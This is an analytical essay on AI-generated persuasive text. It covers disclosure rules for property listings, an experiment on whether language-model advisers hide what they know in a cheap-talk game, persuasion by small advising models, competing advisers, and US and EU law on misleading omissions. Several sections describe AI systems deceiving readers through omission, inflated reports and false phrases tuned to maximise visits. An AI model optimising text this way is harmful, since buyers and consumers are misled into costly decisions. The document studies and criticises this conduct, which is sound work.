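| Minimum average gain for the buyer | Most visits per home | Share of the worst homes that get the phrase |
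|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 17% |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

A seller who guarantees the buyer half of what full disclosure offers loses only one visit in seven, while a seller who discloses everything loses more than half of the visits.

Critics can reply that sellers don't have to add the constraint. Without it, the same program finds the rule that leaves the buyer with no gain, and does so more reliably than a human copywriter would.

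### The case against

The main objection is that the method optimises what to leave out. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception by language models as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whether or not the model intends to mislead. A model can do this by fabricating, by omitting relevant facts, or by making true statements that mislead through emphasis or implication.

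By that definition, the seller's optimal listing deceives buyers who take its phrase literally but not buyers who know the rule behind it, no matter how little the listing reveals. Few readers know the rule behind a generated text, so designers should plan for readers who take the text literally.

Existing tests would mostly miss the problem. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. They explain that omission is hard to test because someone first has to specify what the model should have said. The defenders can rightly reply that a disclosure rule does specify this, so an auditor can compare each listing with the rule and see which facts are missing.

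Personalisation is harder to defend. In the earlier example, one in three of the adviser's students is strong. If half of the employers lose 1 by hiring a weak student and the other half lose only 2/3, the tolerant half will hire a student who they believe has a 0.4 chance of being strong, while the strict half require 0.5. An adviser who has to write the same letters for everyone does best to satisfy the strict employers, and gets two-thirds of the students hired. The tolerant employers then gain 0.11 per student, because the letters are more reliable than those employers need.

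An adviser who can tell the employers apart will send the tolerant ones less reliable letters. Those employers then hire 83 percent of the students and gain nothing. Personalisation removes the protection they had when they received the same letters as the strict employers.

Personalised text also helps readers when the writer shares their goals, since it can skip what they don't care about. An auditor could in principle check each version separately. But checking a rule that gives the phrase to half of the worst homes took about 220 texts, so checking a generator with 1,000 reader profiles would take about 220,000.

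### Whether model advisers hide what they know

A language model might not use its advantage over the reader, even when its instructions give it a reason to. *Truthful AI Advisors* tests this with a cheap-talk game that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, such as a quality score, and sends the reader a message. The reader wants to estimate the number exactly, while the adviser wants the estimate to be too high by an amount b.

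If both sides play strategically, the adviser can credibly report only which interval the number is in, because with a finer report the adviser would be tempted to claim a higher value. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so fewer intervals fit when the bias b is larger. At b = 0.12 there are two intervals, one below 0.26 and one above it.

The original design covered four models, five levels of bias and three prompts: one neutral, one telling the model to maximise its payoff, and one stressing honesty. The researchers later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and two more prompts, for 39,569 messages in all. The table shows averages for the three original prompts on a scale from 0 (useless messages) to 1 (full revelation). It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often.

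| Bias b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Informativeness in equilibrium | Informativeness observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than the equilibrium predicts, but they weren't literally honest. They typically reported the true number plus their bias. A reader who knows the bias can subtract it. Even a reader who believes the inflated number has an error of only about 0.12 at the highest bias, compared with a typical 0.19 for a fully rational reader in the equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

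The reasoning models could play the equilibrium when told how many intervals it has. They stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older models almost never did. As a check, the researchers also told the models an impossible number of intervals. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode this instruction with any frequency, stating the true intervals in 9 to 35 percent of messages, so the others may have been reproducing a known formula.

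This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because being vague hurt the advisers. Their "reader" was a statistical program that was fitted to their messages and learned to undo any consistent exaggeration. With this reader, using the intervals made the advisers' results worse in 29 of 32 comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that the models might behave differently where vagueness helps them, and a property listing is such a case.

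The researchers' first analysis was also seriously wrong. The program put "Interval 7" and the number 0.51 on the same scale, so it classified GPT-5.5 as using two intervals in a condition where 80 percent of the model's messages stated the seven correct ones. The researchers caught the error by checking the text of the messages, and anyone auditing a generator should do the same.

### A small adviser for a large model

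Persuasion can also serve the reader if the sender's payoff depends on the reader doing well. *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this, using models that are now far out of date. A small model advised a larger one on mathematics and programming problems. For each problem, Llama 3 8B wrote seven hints, and the adviser learned to select the hint that made the correct answer most likely. The larger model needed no training.

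The advisers were GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. For each task, the table gives the average percentage of problems that the eleven receiving models solved.

| What the receiver saw | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 35.3 | 7.1 | 30.6 |
| All seven hints | 40.8 | 11.6 | 29.2 |
| One random hint | 43.5 | 9.1 | 28.6 |
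| Hint chosen by GPT-2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 32.5 |
| Hint chosen by Phi-2 | 53.2 | 12.7 | 35.6 |

Bai and colleagues report average improvements of 22.5, 39.0 and 24.7 percent for Phi-2, but these are relative to a random hint. In programming, where a random hint lowered performance, the improvement over no hint is only 16 percent.

The results show that choosing a good hint helps, but they give little support to the persuasion model. Bai and colleagues assume that the adviser announces its strategy and that the receiver updates by Bayes' rule. Both sides want the correct answer, so a Bayesian receiver should do best with all seven hints, but in school mathematics the receivers did worse with seven than with one chosen at random. Bai and colleagues suggest that too much information disperses a model's attention, so the problem would be limited attention rather than conflicting interests. The guarantee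 that receivers do no worse with hints than without them also failed slightly, since two of the eleven receivers solved fewer programming problems with GPT-2's hints than with none.

### Competing advisers

A reader who can't find an adviser with the right goals may be able to use several with different wrong ones. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, assume that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs Uᵢ comes close to the user's payoff u:

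|Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε for every action a and state ω

The weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε measures how far the advisers as a group are from the user's goals.

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two homes, each with its own agent. Both agents care about the buyer's satisfaction, but each also gets a bonus of 0.3 if the buyer picks that agent's home. Neither agent is trustworthy alone, but the average of their payoffs is the buyer's payoff plus 0.15 whichever home the buyer picks, so ε is zero.

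Collina and colleagues prove that the buyer then does as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly loyal agent, provided such an agent could show the buyer which home is better. Either agent could switch to telling the buyer everything, and the outcome would be the same whichever of them did it. In equilibrium, neither gains by switching, so the average of their payoffs is no higher under full disclosure. That average equals the buyer's payoff plus a constant, so the buyer would not gain from full disclosure either.

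When the match is imperfect, the buyer loses at most 2ε. For example, if the buyer can also walk away, both agents share an interest in preventing that. With equal weights, ε then rises to 0.075 and the maximum loss to 0.15.

In the example with four kinds of home, the condition fails completely if every adviser wants the reader to visit whatever the home is like, because an average of payoffs that ignore the home's quality also ignores it. More advisers help only if their biases differ and at least some of them care how things turn out for the reader.

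Two variants relax other assumptions. In one, the user honestly reports the expected value of each action during the conversation, then chooses with some randomness, favouring better actions. The user needs to learn only roughly how good each action is, but the guarantee requires impractically long conversations. With two actions, reducing one of its error terms to 0.1 with 90 percent probability takes about 60 trillion rounds by the paper's formula.

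The other variant is more practical. The user evaluates all the advisers and then deals only with the one who offers the most helpful rule. The 2ε guarantee holds even if a perfectly loyal adviser couldn't convey everything.

Collina and colleagues tested whether the main condition is plausible by giving GPT-4.1 mini 100 variations of a prompt and comparing the resulting ratings with a target. The best weighted combination of ratings had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single prompt for moral judgments, and 71 to 75 percent less for film ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single prompt on films. These figures are average errors, while the condition as stated limits the largest error. The moral target also came from a language model. On real survey answers, combinations of nine models similarly matched individual people better than any one model did.

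In small simulated games with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and adding a second adviser often brought a large improvement. But the advisers in these games play an equilibrium and the user responds optimally to their rules, both of which Collina and colleagues name as limitations. A reader who doesn't know how an adviser selects facts is no better off with several advisers than with one.

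### What the law says about omissions

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and its test for deception doesn't assume a Bayesian reader. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and likely to affect that consumer's choice. An omission counts if the missing fact is needed to keep a claim or a reasonable expectation from being misleading, but sellers don't have to volunteer every fact that would benefit consumers.

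If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react, so personalised text may face a more specific test. The FTC also presumes that an omission affects consumers' choices if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the fact. A computed disclosure rule could make the seller's knowledge easy to prove, because the seller would have calculated how many visits it would lose by mentioning the street.

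The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) goes further. It covers businesses dealing with consumers, so it would apply to a brokerage. Under it, even factually correct information is misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and change a decision. Omitting information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or presenting it ambiguously, is also misleading if it is likely to change the decision. In an offer to sell, the product's main characteristics count as such information, although regulators have to allow for limits on space.

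The table applies these tests to the listing example. Its answers are judgments about general rules, and housing often has additional rules.

| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| State only whether the home is renovated | Possibly lawful, unless the listing implies a quiet street | Probably misleading if noise is a main characteristic |
| "Quiet street or recent renovation", only where true | Risky if reasonable buyers expect both | Probably misleading, because it is ambiguous |
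| The same phrase, also for 58% of the worst homes | False statement | False statement |
| "Worth a visit" for the same homes | Risky, because nobody may honestly hold the opinion | Probably misleading if it replaces the main characteristics |

Publishing the 58 percent figure might not stop the false phrase from being misleading. In the theory, the phrase doesn't deceive a buyer who knows the figure, but the FTC warns that a formal disclaimer may not correct a misleading message. European law offers one way to make a published rule binding. If a business says it follows a code of conduct, breaking a firm and verifiable commitment in that code counts as misleading when it is likely to change consumers' decisions.

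Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that do so by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A wasted viewing is unlikely to count as significant harm, but a ruinous purchase might.

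In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which addresses AI companies that steer their systems' output towards undisclosed ideological objectives. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the agency not to adopt it, arguing that it wrongly treats AI output as inherently neutral and reliable. Under the proposal, a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by truthfully stating its model's aims. The proposal isn't aimed at sales copy, but a brokerage could easily state that its generator aims to bring in visits, and buyers would still not know how often it leaves out a noisy street.
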